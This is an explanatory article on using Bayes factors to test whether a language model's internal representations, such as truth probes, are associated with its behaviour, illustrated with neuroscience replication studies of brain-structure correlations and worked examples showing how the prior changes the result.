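# Bayes factors for testing whether a model's internal representations are associated with its behaviour

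## What is tested, and what a Bayes factor measures

A Bayes factor is a number that compares how well two hypotheses predicted the same data. It can favour the hypothesis that two things are unrelated as well as the hypothesis that they are associated, which is why neuroscientists use it to test whether a brain measurement is associated with a person's or animal's behaviour. Similarly, interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained neural networks, often find internal structure that seems relevant to behaviour and must then work out whether the two are associated at all.

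Suppose a language model processes the sentence "The city of Paris is in Spain", and a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input classifies the sentence as false. The question is whether that classification is associated with the answer the model gives when a user asks whether Paris is in Spain.

### Probes, answers and association

As a network processes an input, each unit produces a number, called its activation. A representation is the pattern of activations for that input, or a feature or score that someone computes from the pattern. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a network's representations. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses a typical method. The researchers record the activations at one layer of the network for the last token (a word or piece of a word) of each statement. They fit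 a logistic regression to 70 per cent of the statements, labelled true or false, and keep the other 30 per cent for testing. The fitted weights form a direction in the space of activations, and a new statement's position along that direction determines its score.

Such probes can be very accurate. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites one by Bürger and colleagues that separated true from false statements with 94 per cent accuracy, using the activations at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. That figure concerns the truth of the statements, whereas the question above concerns the model's answers. Behaviour here means what the network outputs, measured as a choice, a probability or a rate over a set of inputs. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) tested older models on the same questions by asking them and by probing them. On one set of factual claims, GPT-J's answers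 were right 50.4 per cent of the time and the probe's 71.0 per cent. On a set of yes/no questions, the two methods differed by less than one percentage point. They add that a successful probe does not show that the model uses the feature.

Two measured quantities are associated if they are statistically dependent, meaning that knowing one changes what to expect of the other. An association does not by itself show that one causes the other. With truth probes, an obvious confounder is whether the statement is true. A model that mostly answers correctly and a probe that mostly classifies correctly will agree on most statements, even if the model's answers do not depend on the direction the probe identifies. Comparing false statements only with other false statements, or true ones only with other true ones, removes that source of agreement.

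The choice of behavioural measure can determine the result before any statistical analysis. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, check 1,200 logical conclusions. Half followed from their premises and half contained one edit that broke the logic. The model answered YES to all 1,200. A probe on its activations nevertheless ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one about 96 per cent of the time, on types of argument not used to train the probe. Because the model's answer never varied, behaviour measured this way has no association with the activations.

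Villuri and colleagues then examined the margin between the scores that the network assigns to YES and NO just before it answers. The margin ranked valid above invalid conclusions 89 per cent of the time, but every margin favoured YES. Adjusting a single number, the threshold between YES and NO, raised the model's accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. The probe's accuracy was 89.8 per cent. These two accuracies imply that the probe and the adjusted margin agree on at least 70.8 per cent of the items, whereas unrelated readings would agree on about half. The network's internal representations are therefore clearly associated with its behaviour if behaviour means the margin, but show no association if it means the printed word. The problem remains in larger models. The 8B version printed neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 free answers, and its accuracy was 84.8 per cent when it answered freely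 but 94.3 per cent when it had to choose between the two words.

### Many inputs, or many networks

Researchers can look for an association within a single network by feeding it many inputs and recording a representation score and a behaviour score for each. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, did this with short factual questions. Tran trained a probe to predict whether the model's first answer was correct, froze it, and tracked its score after the user's next message. Qwen2.5-7B kept 81 wrong answers when asked to answer again. These came from 80 distinct questions, and the probe's score rose on 79 of them. The score also rose when the model switched from a wrong answer to the right one. A score that tracked truth would not be expected to rise when an answer stays wrong, and Tran concludes that the score is associated with the answer the model keeps. This finding is about one network. Llama-3-8B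 gave some support after Tran trimmed its answers, but in four other models the pattern did not hold on questions outside the probe's training set. Tran also calls the evidence correlational, because the study did not change the activations to test whether the answers would change.

The alternative is to give each network one representation score and one behaviour score, and to test whether networks with higher representation scores also have higher behaviour scores. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) compared 14 variants of the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. Each model received a student's answers to one psychological questionnaire and predicted the student's answers to six others. The behaviour score measured how strongly the model's predictions reproduced, or exaggerated, the correlations between traits among 272 Taiwanese students. The representation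 score measured how closely the arrangement of 16 trait directions in the model's activations matched those human correlations. Across the 14 variants, the two scores correlated at r = 0.68, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.19 to 0.87.

Fourteen variants is a small sample, and the effective sample size is probably smaller. The variants come from two families, and those in the same family share training data and design. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that their intervals do not establish the result for unrelated families.

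A Bayes factor, like a p-value, takes the number of independent observations as given, and miscounting them can reverse the conclusion. In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, Rahbar (2026) took a direction for grammatical correctness from a model's activations in one language, added it to the activations while the model read another language, and tested whether this worked less well between distant languages. The 17 languages form 272 ordered pairs. Counting every pair as a separate observation gives p = 0.0006, while counting the languages instead gives p = 0.155.

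### From two predictions to one ratio

The null hypothesis, H0, holds that representation and behaviour are unrelated. The alternative, H1, holds that they go together. H0 makes a definite prediction, but "they go together" does not, because the association might be faint or nearly perfect. To get a prediction out of H1 one has to spread probability over the possible sizes of the association before seeing the data. This spread is the effect-size prior. Writing θ for the unknown size, the probability that a hypothesis gave to the data is then

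p(data | H) = ∫ p(data | θ, H) p(θ | H) dθ

This is the marginal likelihood, also called the model evidence. The textbook chapter *Bayes factors* describes the calculation in words: evaluate the likelihood at every possible value of θ, weight each result by the prior plausibility of that value, and add them up. The Bayes factor is the ratio of two such numbers:

BF10 = p(data | H1) / p(data | H0), and BF01 = 1 / BF10

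A BF10 above 1 favours the association and a BF01 above 1 favours its absence.

Suppose a model accepts false statements half the time, and we count how often its answers agree with the probe's on 100 such statements. If the two are unrelated, each statement has a 0.5 chance of agreement, and the binomial formula gives the probability of any count. Under H1, every rate of agreement from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Averaging over this flat prior gives each of the 101 possible counts a probability of 1/101, or about 0.0099.

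| Agreements out of 100 | Probability under H0 | Probability under H1 | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0796 | 0.0099 | BF01 = 8.0 |
| 60 | 0.0108 | 0.0099 | BF01 = 1.1 |
| 65 | 0.0009 | 0.0099 | BF10 = 11.5 |

Fifty agreements support the null, because H0 concentrates its probability near 50 while H1 spreads it thinly over all possible counts. Sixty-five agreements support an association. Sixty provide little evidence either way, because both hypotheses assign that count almost the same probability. A Bayes factor can therefore support an effect, support the absence of an effect, or show that the data are too uninformative to favour either.

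However, a Bayes factor can support the null only against a particular alternative. *Bayes factors cannot provide evidence for the null hypothesis* argues that a test against a default alternative can therefore favour the null even when the data are consistent with medium or large effects. In the made-up case, for example, 55 agreements give a BF01 of 4.9 against the flat prior, but 1.0 against an alternative that predicted agreement on exactly 60 per cent of statements. The objection seems right, though it does not make the calculation wrong. Anyone who reports a BF01 ought to name the alternative it was calculated against.

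A Bayes factor is also not yet the probability of a hypothesis. For that one needs the prior odds, meaning how probable the two hypotheses were relative to each other before the data came in. These are distinct from the effect-size prior, which spreads probability over sizes within H1. *Replication of null results* describes the Bayes factor as the factor that updates the one set of odds into the other:

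posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

If the prior odds are even and BF01 = 10, the posterior odds are 10 to 1 for the null, so the null has a probability of 10/11, or about 0.91. If the prior odds are instead 10 to 1 for an association, the same Bayes factor gives the null and the association a probability of 0.5 each. Someone who reads "BF01 = 10" as "the null is ten times as probable as the association" is therefore assuming even prior odds.

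The usual labels for the size of a Bayes factor go back to the statistician Harold Jeffreys, who divided evidence into grades at half-powers of ten, roughly 3, 10, 30 and 100. A Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is now called anecdotal evidence, between 3 and 10 moderate, and between 10 and 30 strong. The same steps apply below 1 for the other hypothesis, so a BF10 between 1/10 and 1/3 is moderate evidence for the null. These labels and cut-offs are conventions. "Moderate" was once "substantial", and Statlect's *Jeffreys scale* also gives a rival scale by Kass and Raftery, with cut-offs at 3, 20 and 150. A boundary can also mean little in practice. *Behavioral markers of motor reserve*, a study of movement in older people, reports BF10 values of 0.36 and 0.26 for two of its measures and treats both as the same weak evidence, although they fall on either side of 1/3.

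### Why a p-value leaves null results unclear

A p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. A low p-value counts against the null, but a high one does not reliably count in its favour. In the made-up case, 7 agreements out of 10 give p = 0.34 and 55 out of 100 give p = 0.37, yet BF01 is 1.3 for the ten statements and 4.9 for the hundred. The small sample provides almost no evidence either way, while the larger one provides moderate evidence that the probe and the answers are unrelated, at least when the alternative hypothesis has a flat prior.

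Keysers, Gazzola and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Using Bayes factor hypothesis testing in neuroscience to establish evidence of absence*, showed the problem by simulation. They drew samples of between 5 and 100 random numbers from a normal distribution with a true mean of zero, so there was no effect to find. They drew 1,000 samples of each size and tested each one for a mean above zero. At every sample size, about 5 per cent of the p-values fell below 0.05, as expected, and the rest were spread evenly up to 1. A p-value near 0.9 was therefore no more frequent with 100 observations than with 5, although 100 observations with a mean near zero are stronger evidence that there is no effect.

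Unlike the p-values, the Bayes factors supported the null more often as the number of observations grew. They gave at least moderate evidence for it in 40 per cent of samples with 5 observations, 67 per cent with 20 and 86 per cent with 100. At each size, about 4 per cent of samples or fewer wrongly favoured an effect. The two measures differ because a p-value is calculated from the null's predictions alone, so it cannot show that the null predicted the data better than an alternative did.

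Keysers and colleagues also constructed two data sets modelled on a rat experiment. Half the animals received a drug that silences the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain, to test whether they would freeze less on hearing a tone they had learned to fear. Neither data set gave a significant result (p = 0.7 and p = 0.11). The Bayes factor was 4.5 in favour of no reduction for the first and almost exactly 1 for the second. The first data set is therefore some evidence that the region is not needed for this response, but the second favours neither hypothesis, so more rats would be needed to decide between them.

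Studies that compare whole networks run into this quickly. Among the seven variants that Hsu and colleagues tested before instruction training (the later stage that teaches a model to follow requests), the correlation was 0.17, with p = 0.71. Is that evidence of no association? Wagenmakers, Marsman and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I*, test correlations with a flat prior that makes every value from −1 to 1 equally plausible. Under that prior, r = 0.17 in seven networks gives a BF01 of about 2, which settles nothing. In fact seven networks could never have settled it in favour of the null. When the observed correlation is exactly zero, the most favourable result the null can have, BF10 reduces to

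BF10 = ½ ∫ (1 − ρ²)^((n−1)/2) dρ, with ρ running from −1 to 1

where n is the number of networks. For n = 7 this makes BF01 equal to 2.2. It takes 14 networks to pass 3 and 157 to pass 10. A prediction about direction can help. If the prior covers only positive correlations, a negative result counts more heavily for the null than it would under a prior that covers both directions, although a result of exactly zero counts the same. Keysers and colleagues recommend such one-sided tests for this reason, wherever the theory does predict a direction.

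Across all 14 variants, the correlation of 0.68 gives a BF10 of about 8 under the flat prior. This would be moderate evidence for an association if the variants were independent, but they are not, so the evidence is weaker.

### The size of the association

A Bayes factor does not give the size of an association. Estimating the size requires the posterior distribution, which is the effect-size prior updated with the data. Updating shifts probability towards the sizes that fit the data better. A 95 per cent credible interval is a range that contains 95 per cent of the posterior probability.

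Wagenmakers and colleagues tested the correlation between the relative height of US presidential candidates and their share of the popular vote. Over 46 elections, r was 0.39, BF10 was 6.33, and the 95 per cent credible interval ran from 0.11 to 0.60. So there is moderate evidence that taller candidates win more votes, but the link could be anything from slight to considerable. The Bayes factor and the posterior come from the same calculation. The flat prior has a height of 0.5 at a correlation of zero, the posterior's height there is 6.33 times lower, and that ratio is the Bayes factor. The interval, unlike the Bayes factor, assumes that there is an association and describes its size. Keysers and colleagues point out that an interval that includes zero cannot, on its own, distinguish evidence of absence from a lack of evidence.

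The difference between strong evidence for an association and a strong association matters especially in experiments on a single network, because a study can easily use thousands of inputs. In the false-statements example, if the probe and the model's answers agree on 5,250 out of 10,000 statements, BF10 under the flat prior is about 3,400, which is extreme evidence on any scale. But the credible interval for the rate of agreement runs from 51.5 to 53.5 per cent, so the probe predicts the model's answers only slightly better than chance. The earlier result of 65 agreements out of 100 gave a BF10 of only 11.5 but a higher interval, from about 55 to 74 per cent.

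## Brain structure and behaviour: 17 reported correlations tested again

Studies that compare whole networks have the same design as many studies of people, in which each participant contributes one brain measurement and one behaviour score. By the early 2010s, some of these studies of people had reported well-publicised correlations. One group reported that people with more grey matter (the tissue that contains most of the brain's nerve cell bodies) in certain regions had more Facebook friends. Others linked brain structure to distractibility, reward-seeking and political orientation.

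In *A purely confirmatory replication study of structural brain-behavior correlations*, Boekel, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2015) tested 17 reported correlations between brain structure and behaviour on new participants, because they knew of no earlier independent attempt to replicate such findings. They used Bayes factors so that finding no correlation could count as evidence against the original claim.

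### One region and one direction per prediction

The participants were 36 psychology undergraduates with an average age of 20, whose brains the Amsterdam group had already scanned for another project. Between 25 and 50 days after the scan, each student spent an hour and a half on questionnaires and computer tasks. The 17 predictions came from five papers:

- Forstmann and colleagues (2010) reported that people with stronger connections between two movement-related areas switch more flexibly between fast and careful decisions (one prediction).
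- Kanai and colleagues (2012) reported that grey matter volume rises with the number of Facebook friends in five regions, and with the size of a person's real-world social network in one.
- Xu and colleagues (2012) linked properties of white matter, the brain's wiring, to scores on a reward-seeking questionnaire (four predictions).
- Kanai, Dong and colleagues (2011) reported that distractible people have more grey matter in one region and less in another (two predictions).
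- Westlye and colleagues (2011) linked thicker cortex to lower scores on two measures of attention (four predictions).

Boekel and colleagues put their analysis plan online in June 2012, before they looked at any data, and sent it to the original authors, who agreed to it. The plan covered nine studies. They later dropped one because the students' political views varied too little, and three because of problems with the maps of the relevant brain regions.

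Those maps were central to the design. An MRI scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, and researchers who don't know where to look have to test each one. This typically means tens to hundreds of thousands of tests (Spisak, Bingel and Wager, 2023, *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*). With 100,000 voxels and a threshold of p < 0.05, about 5,000 would pass by chance. Researchers therefore set much stricter thresholds in such searches, which makes it easy to miss a real but modest correlation.

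To avoid the search, Boekel and colleagues asked the original authors for maps of the regions where the correlations had appeared. They averaged the brain measurement over each region to get one number per student, so each prediction required only one test. Using the same regions for every student relies on software that aligns each brain to a common template, and separately trained networks have no such template. Within a single network, though, a researcher can similarly use one set of inputs to choose a probe's layer and the expected sign of the correlation, then test the prediction on another set.

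The original papers also supplied the direction of each correlation, so the alternative hypothesis could leave out half of the possible values. Boekel and colleagues calculated

BF10 = ∫₀¹ (1 − ρ²)^((n−1)/2) / (1 − ρr)^(n−3/2) dρ

where n is the number of people, r is the correlation observed among them, and ρ is a possible value of the true correlation. The fraction inside the integral gives the probability of the data under a true correlation of ρ, relative to their probability under a true correlation of zero. It equals 1 when ρ = 0. The default prior gives every value from 0 to 1 the same weight, so the integral is simply the average of this ratio. Where the prediction was a negative correlation, they reversed the sign of one variable first.

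Among the 36 students, the correlation between distractibility and the volume of the left superior parietal lobe, a region towards the top and back of the brain, was 0.22. That result is about 2.3 times as likely if the true correlation is 0.2 as it is if the true correlation is zero, and about 1.1 times as likely if the true correlation is 0.4. The ratio falls to 0.36 at 0.5 and to 0.05 at 0.6. Half of the prior lies above 0.5, where the ratios are low, and this pulls the average down to 0.81. BF01 is therefore 1.24, which very slightly favours no correlation, although the correlation among the students was in the predicted direction.

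### The results

Sixteen of the 17 Bayes factors favoured the null. Five of the 17 tests, those based on Forstmann's and Xu's papers, used diffusion imaging, a type of MRI that traces white-matter fibres through the movement of water. In a *Corrigendum* to the study, Keuken, Ly and colleagues (2017) reported an error in all five. The scanner's software had added an average of the diffusion images to the end of each file, and the analysis had treated this average as a separate measurement. Removing the average changed the brain measurements considerably but did not change any of the five conclusions.

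The error did not affect the other twelve tests. The table gives each correlation, with its sample size in brackets, and its BF01 under two priors.

| Behaviour and brain region | Original r | New r | BF01, default prior | BF01, replication prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook friends, left middle temporal gyrus | 0.35 (125) | 0.18 (34) | 1.73 | 1.06 |
| Facebook friends, right superior temporal sulcus | 0.35 (125) | 0.11 (35) | 2.66 | 2.06 |
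| Facebook friends, right entorhinal cortex | 0.35 (125) | 0.06 (35) | 3.51 | 3.32 |
| Facebook friends, left amygdala | 0.30 (125) | −0.14 (34) | 7.76 | 9.56 |
| Facebook friends, right amygdala | 0.32 (125) | 0.02 (34) | 4.35 | 3.88 |
| Real-world network, right amygdala | 0.26 (65) | 0.30 (33) | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Distractibility, left superior parietal lobe | 0.38 (144) | 0.22 (36) | 1.24 | 0.73 |
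| Distractibility, left middle prefrontal cortex | −0.28 (144) | −0.19 (36) | 1.51 | 0.67 |
| Executive control, left anterior cingulate | −0.21 (132) | −0.18 (35) | 1.71 | 0.67 |
| Executive control, left superior temporal gyrus | −0.15 (132) | −0.14 (35) | 2.23 | 0.81 |
| Executive control, right middle temporal gyrus | −0.13 (132) | −0.19 (35) | 1.60 | 0.65 |
| Alerting, left superior parietal lobe | −0.26 (132) | 0.16 (35) | 8.58 | 7.70 |

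Under the default prior, eleven of these twelve results favour the null, but seven of the eleven have a BF01 below 3 and so provide only weak evidence. The two largest values come from correlations in the opposite direction to the one predicted. In this one-sided test with 36 people, a correlation of exactly zero gives a BF01 of about 4.8, and only a correlation in the opposite direction can give a much higher value.

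The one exception concerns the right amygdala and the size of a person's real-world social network. The new correlation was slightly larger than the original, and its p-value of 0.041 was the only one of the twelve below 0.05. On its own, that p-value is weak evidence, because twelve tests would produce 0.6 such p-values on average if no correlations existed. The Bayes factor also gives only weak support, favouring the association by 1.75 to 1. Boekel and colleagues had said that they would count a replication as successful if the Bayes factor supported the prediction. This one succeeded by that rule, although they wrote in their discussion that they could not replicate any of the 17.

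### The same data under two priors

The last column of the table comes from a second analysis, which Boekel and colleagues labelled exploratory because it was not in their published plan. The null hypothesis is the same, but the alternative uses a replication prior, which is the posterior distribution from the original study. This test therefore compares zero with a correlation of about the size found in the original study, whereas the default test compares zero with any correlation in the predicted direction.

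For distractibility and the left superior parietal lobe, the original study found r = 0.38 in 144 people, so the posterior for the correlation lies mostly between about 0.23 and 0.51. Some of these values predict the new result better than zero does and some worse, but on average they predict it 1.37 times as well. BF01 therefore falls from 1.24 to 0.73, and the data from the same 36 students now provide slight evidence for the correlation. This happens because the alternative hypothesis no longer gives weight to correlations of 0.6 or 0.8, which nobody had reported and which fit the new data badly.

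Both effects for distractibility and all three for executive control (a measure of how much conflicting information slows a person's responses) favour the null under the default prior but the alternative under the replication prior. The evidence is weak in all five cases under both priors. But anyone who only counts how many results favour the null will get very different impressions, because eleven of the twelve do so under the default prior and six under the replication prior.

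The left superior temporal gyrus shows why a count of this kind can mislead. The new correlation of −0.14 was very close to the original −0.15, yet the default test favours the null by 2.23 to 1. The original correlation, measured in 132 people, gives a BF01 of about 1.1, so by this standard the original study provided hardly any evidence for the effect.

When the original study reported a very high correlation, the replication prior has the opposite effect. Suppose that 36 people show a correlation of exactly zero. This result is twice as probable if the true correlation is zero as it is if the true correlation is 0.2. The ratio rises to 21 for a true correlation of 0.4, about 2,500 for 0.6, and about 58 million for 0.8. After a very high original correlation, most of the replication prior lies on high values like these, so a null result is extremely strong evidence against it. The default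 prior always includes some small correlations, under which a null result is nearly as probable as it is under zero, so BF01 cannot grow as quickly.

In *Trait impulsivity is not related to post-commissural putamen volumes* (2018), Caravaggio, Plavén-Sigray and colleagues retested a correlation of −0.62 from their own earlier, unplanned analysis, in which more impulsive men had less volume in the rear part of the putamen, a structure deep in the brain. When they tested 88 other men with an updated version of the questionnaire, the relationship was slightly positive, and the replication prior gave a BF01 of 607.8. Converting their test statistic to a correlation and using the one-sided default prior instead gives a BF01 of roughly 18, which is still strong evidence for the null. The first BF01 is more than 30 times larger because a correlation near −0.62 predicted the new data so badly, and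 that difference is little evidence about whether a small negative correlation exists.

### Kanai's objections and the size of the sample

Ryota Kanai, first author of two of the five original papers, reviewed the replication and sent his objections to the blogger Neuroskeptic, who published them in *Failed Replications* (2014). At that point the manuscript counted all 17 results as favouring the null, which Kanai thought too strong because he believed one finding had clearly replicated. He also objected that nobody had formally reviewed the methods in advance, and that Boekel and colleagues could not correct the plan's weaknesses once it was public. He argued that averaging over a fixed region would underestimate a correlation because the exact location of the effect is uncertain. Finally, he considered the study underpowered and pointed out that most of the Bayes factors were below 3.

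Boekel and colleagues concede some of this, including that averaging, combined with differences in anatomy, adds noise that could hide a correlation. They also write that there turned out to be better methods for some of the analyses, but they kept to their plan and released the data so that others could try those methods. This seems reasonable, although it leaves open what a better analysis would have found.

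On sample size, they reply that a Bayes factor depends on the data collected, so a small study can still be informative. This is correct, but it does not fully answer Kanai. With 36 people, the default test gives moderate evidence for the null when the observed correlation is below about 0.09, and moderate evidence for an association only when it is above about 0.34. If the true correlation is 0.2, a study this size is more likely to wrongly give at least moderate evidence for the null (about 26 per cent of studies) than to give it for the association (about 19 per cent). The remaining 55 per cent or so would fall between the two thresholds.

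Even the highest default-prior BF01 in the table, 8.58 for the alerting score, does not rule out a small correlation. The alerting score measures how much a warning signal speeds up a person's responses. The data favour the null by 8.58 to 1 over the default-prior alternative, but by only about 2 to 1 over a true correlation of −0.10. Boekel and colleagues' results therefore count against some of the larger correlations in the original papers but provide little evidence against weak ones.

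### Searching and retesting in 466 adults

In *Empirical examination of the replicability of associations between brain structure and psychological variables* (2019), Kharabian Masouleh, Eickhoff and colleagues addressed the problem of sample size with data from 466 healthy adults and 36 psychological scores. They randomly selected a discovery group and searched the whole brain for regions where grey matter volume correlated with a score. They then tested each region they found in a second group, drawn from the remaining participants and matched for age and sex. They repeated this 100 times for every score at each of three discovery group sizes (70, 50 and 30 per cent of the participants), which made 10,800 searches in total.

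For most of the scores, more than 90 per cent of the searches found no significant region. The researchers continued with the three scores that produced one most often. For one of these, a test of perceptual reasoning, at least one region correlated with the score in 83 of the 100 largest discovery groups, but in only 33 of the smallest. The location also varied. Most of the voxels that were ever significant for these three scores were significant in fewer than 10 per cent of the discovery groups.

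In the second group, Kharabian Masouleh and colleagues averaged over each region, as Boekel and colleagues had done, and judged the replication by three criteria. The most lenient required only a correlation in the same direction. The next also required p < 0.05. The strictest required a BF10 above 3 in the one-sided default test that Boekel and colleagues used. The table shows the percentage of regions that met each criterion. It includes age and body mass index, which the researchers used as benchmarks, and a memory score from a separate group of patients.

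| Measure | Same direction | Same direction and p < 0.05 | BF10 above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Body mass index | over 90 | 57 to 75 | over 30 |
| Perceptual reasoning | over 85 | under 31 | under 4 |
| Word-context test | about 75 | 17 to 26 | under 8 |
| Colour-word interference | about 70 | 11 to 17 | under 5 |
| Word-list recall, patients | over 94 | 72 | over 50 |

The replication rate for perceptual reasoning is above 85 per cent or below 4 per cent, depending on the criterion. Part of the gap between the last two columns arises because the Bayes factor threshold is stricter. With 140 people, a one-sided p-value falls below 0.05 at a correlation of about 0.14, while BF10 does not reach 3 until about 0.20. If a region fails the Bayes factor criterion, its data do not necessarily support the null, because some failures are only weak evidence in either direction.

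The benchmarks partly address Kanai's objection to averaging over regions. The researchers averaged in the same way when they tested the correlation between age and grey matter, and it replicated in every region by every criterion. Averaging evidently does not stop a strong association from replicating, though it may still hide a weak one. The patients were 371 people from a study of Alzheimer's disease, with conditions ranging from memory complaints to the disease itself, so both their brains and their memories varied widely. Among them, 84 of 100 searches found a region that correlated with the recall score, compared with fewer than 10 per cent of searches among the healthy adults. The Bayes factor can clearly support a link between brain structure and behaviour when the link is large enough.

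Kharabian Masouleh and colleagues take the high agreement in direction for the three psychological scores as a sign that noise alone does not explain the findings, since noise should produce random signs. Small but real correlations would fit this pattern. However, all 100 splits drew on the same participants, so a chance pattern in that cohort could recur from split to split, which makes the agreement weaker evidence than it would have been across 100 separate studies.

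The correlations in the discovery groups were also inflated. They were all above 0.1 and ran as high as 0.4, but Kharabian Masouleh and colleagues reasoned in a reply to reviewers that a replication rate of about 30 per cent among 326 people would imply a true correlation of no more than 0.08 for perceptual reasoning. The inflation occurs because a search keeps only the regions that pass a threshold, and a region is more likely to pass when chance has raised its correlation. For all three psychological scores, regions with larger correlations in the discovery group did not show larger ones in the second group.

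The replication prior uses the original estimate without correction, which is a serious problem if a search has inflated that estimate. The prior then lies too far from zero, and a null result looks like stronger evidence against the association than it is. A replication Bayes factor in the hundreds may mostly show that the first study overestimated the effect.

Grey matter volume is a crude measurement, and a better one might have led to more replications. Kharabian Masouleh, Eickhoff and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Empirical facts from search for replicable associations between cortical thickness and psychometric variables*, using cortical thickness and 34 psychological scores from about 420 young adults. Again, most scores yielded no significant regions in more than 90 per cent of searches. Significant regions appeared most often for a score measuring how people trade a smaller immediate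 reward against a larger delayed one. Over 89 per cent of those regions replicated by direction, under 9 per cent by significance and under 3 per cent by Bayes factor. The personality trait of openness had the highest replication rate by Bayes factor, the strictest criterion, at just under 16 per cent.

### How many participants it takes

Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) stated their conclusion in their title, *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*. Such studies correlate differences between people with measurements taken across the brain. The reviewers of Kharabian Masouleh and colleagues had already pointed out that in the UK Biobank, a very large British health study, the strongest correlation between a cognitive score and this type of structural scan was only 0.10. A study needs about 800 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting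 a correlation that small at p < 0.05, even without correcting for testing many regions.

The default Bayes factor gives similar numbers. When the observed correlation is exactly 0.10, the one-sided test favours the null in samples of up to about 400 people. BF10 reaches 3 at around 700 people and 10 at around 1,000. A replication with 36 participants, or even 326, would therefore tend to favour the null even if it reproduced such a correlation exactly.

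In their reply to Marek and colleagues, Spisak and colleagues argue that multivariate studies don't always need thousands of participants and that moderate samples can be enough. These studies combine signals from many parts of the brain into one predictive model instead of testing each voxel separately. Their argument is relevant to neural networks because a probe also combines many units into a single score.

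For comparisons between whole networks, the number of networks needed depends on the size of the association. A sample of 14 model variants, like that of Hsu and colleagues, is too small to detect a correlation of 0.10. Their reported correlation of 0.68 is much easier to detect, but it is a first estimate. In ten of the twelve brain results in the first table above, the original correlation shrank or changed sign when Boekel and colleagues tested it again.

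## One correlation across 103 trained networks, under different priors

Suppose that someone trains 103 networks independently, far more than the 14 that Hsu and colleagues compared. For each network, they record a representation score, such as a probe's accuracy on true and false statements, and a behaviour rate, such as the share of those statements the network itself judges correctly. Across the 103 networks, the two measures correlate at r = 0.20. The example is invented and its numbers were chosen for convenience, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on the prior.

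### From the correlation to the Bayes factor

The first step is to transform the correlation with a formula due to the statistician Ronald Fisher:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

For r = 0.20 this gives z = 0.203. The transformation is useful because the sampling error of z is close to normal, with a standard error of s = 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of networks, so s = 0.1 for 103 networks. *Analytic Posteriors for Pearson's Correlation Coefficient* (2015) derives exact formulas for the untransformed correlation under a large class of priors, but the approximation makes the role of the prior easier to see.

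ζ is the true correlation after the same transformation, so z ~ N(ζ, s²). The null hypothesis sets ζ to zero. The alternative needs a prior on ζ, and a simple choice is a normal distribution centred on zero, ζ ~ N(0, τ²). The width τ reflects how large the association might be.

Under the null, z comes from a normal distribution with variance s². Under the alternative, z is the sum of two independent normal quantities, the true value and the sampling error, so its variance is s² + τ². The two marginal likelihoods are the heights of these curves at the observed z, and dividing one by the other gives

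BF10 = √(s² / (s² + τ²)) · exp[z²τ² / (2s²(s² + τ²))]

The square root is always below 1 and shrinks as τ grows, because a wider prior spreads the alternative's predictions over more possible results. The exponential is above 1 whenever z differs from zero, but it can't exceed exp(z²/2s²), which is 7.8 here. For any data, a wide enough prior therefore makes the product of the two factors less than 1.

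| τ | Prior probability of a correlation beyond ±0.5 | BF10 for r = 0.20 | 95% credible interval for ζ | BF01 if r had been 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost 0 | 1.98 | −0.037 to 0.240 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 7% | 2.01 | −0.003 to 0.368 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 58% | 0.76 | 0.006 to 0.396 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 85% | 0.26 | 0.007 to 0.398 | 30.0 |

The same correlation favours an association by 2 to 1 when the prior width τ is 0.3 and favours the null by almost 4 to 1 when τ is 3. Lovric (2025) shows in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox* that every result with |z|/s above 1 has exactly one "flip point", a prior width at which the Bayes factor crosses 1. Here the flip point is τ ≈ 0.75. By Lovric's equations, the width most favourable to the association is τ ≈ 0.18, which gives a BF10 of 2.3.

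BF10 is at most 2.3 under any normal prior centred on zero, even though the two-sided p-value is 0.043, which many researchers would call significant. If the researcher had predicted a positive correlation, BF10 at τ = 0.3 would rise to 3.9.

The credible interval hardly depends on the prior once τ is well above s. The posterior for ζ is normal, with mean zτ²/(s² + τ²) and variance s²τ²/(s² + τ²), and as τ grows both approach the values that the data alone would give. Raising τ from 0.3 to 3 moves the ends of the interval by 0.01 and 0.03. At τ = 0.3 the interval just includes zero, although the Bayes factor favours an association. At τ = 3 the interval excludes zero, although the Bayes factor favours the null.

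Both calculations are correct. The interval depends mainly on which values fit the data, and only those near 0.2 do. The Bayes factor also depends on how much prior probability the alternative places near 0.2, and a prior ten times as wide places about a tenth as much there. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) points out that this dependence on the prior's width persists however much data one collects. That can surprise people who know Bayesian methods mainly from estimation, where priors usually matter less as data accumulate.

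### A correlation of zero, and Lindley's paradox

If the observed correlation is exactly zero, the exponential equals 1 and the formula reduces to

BF01 = √(1 + τ²/s²)

The last column of the table gives the results. Changing τ from 0.3 to 3 raises BF01 from 3.2 to 30, so a researcher could get strong evidence for the null from these data through the choice of prior alone.

Since s² = 1/(n − 3), the same formula implies that BF01 grows only with the square root of the number of networks, so evidence for the null builds up slowly. At τ = 0.3, BF01 reaches 10 with about 1,100 networks and 100 with about 111,000, even if the observed correlation is always exactly zero. If there is a real association, the evidence for it grows exponentially with the number of networks.

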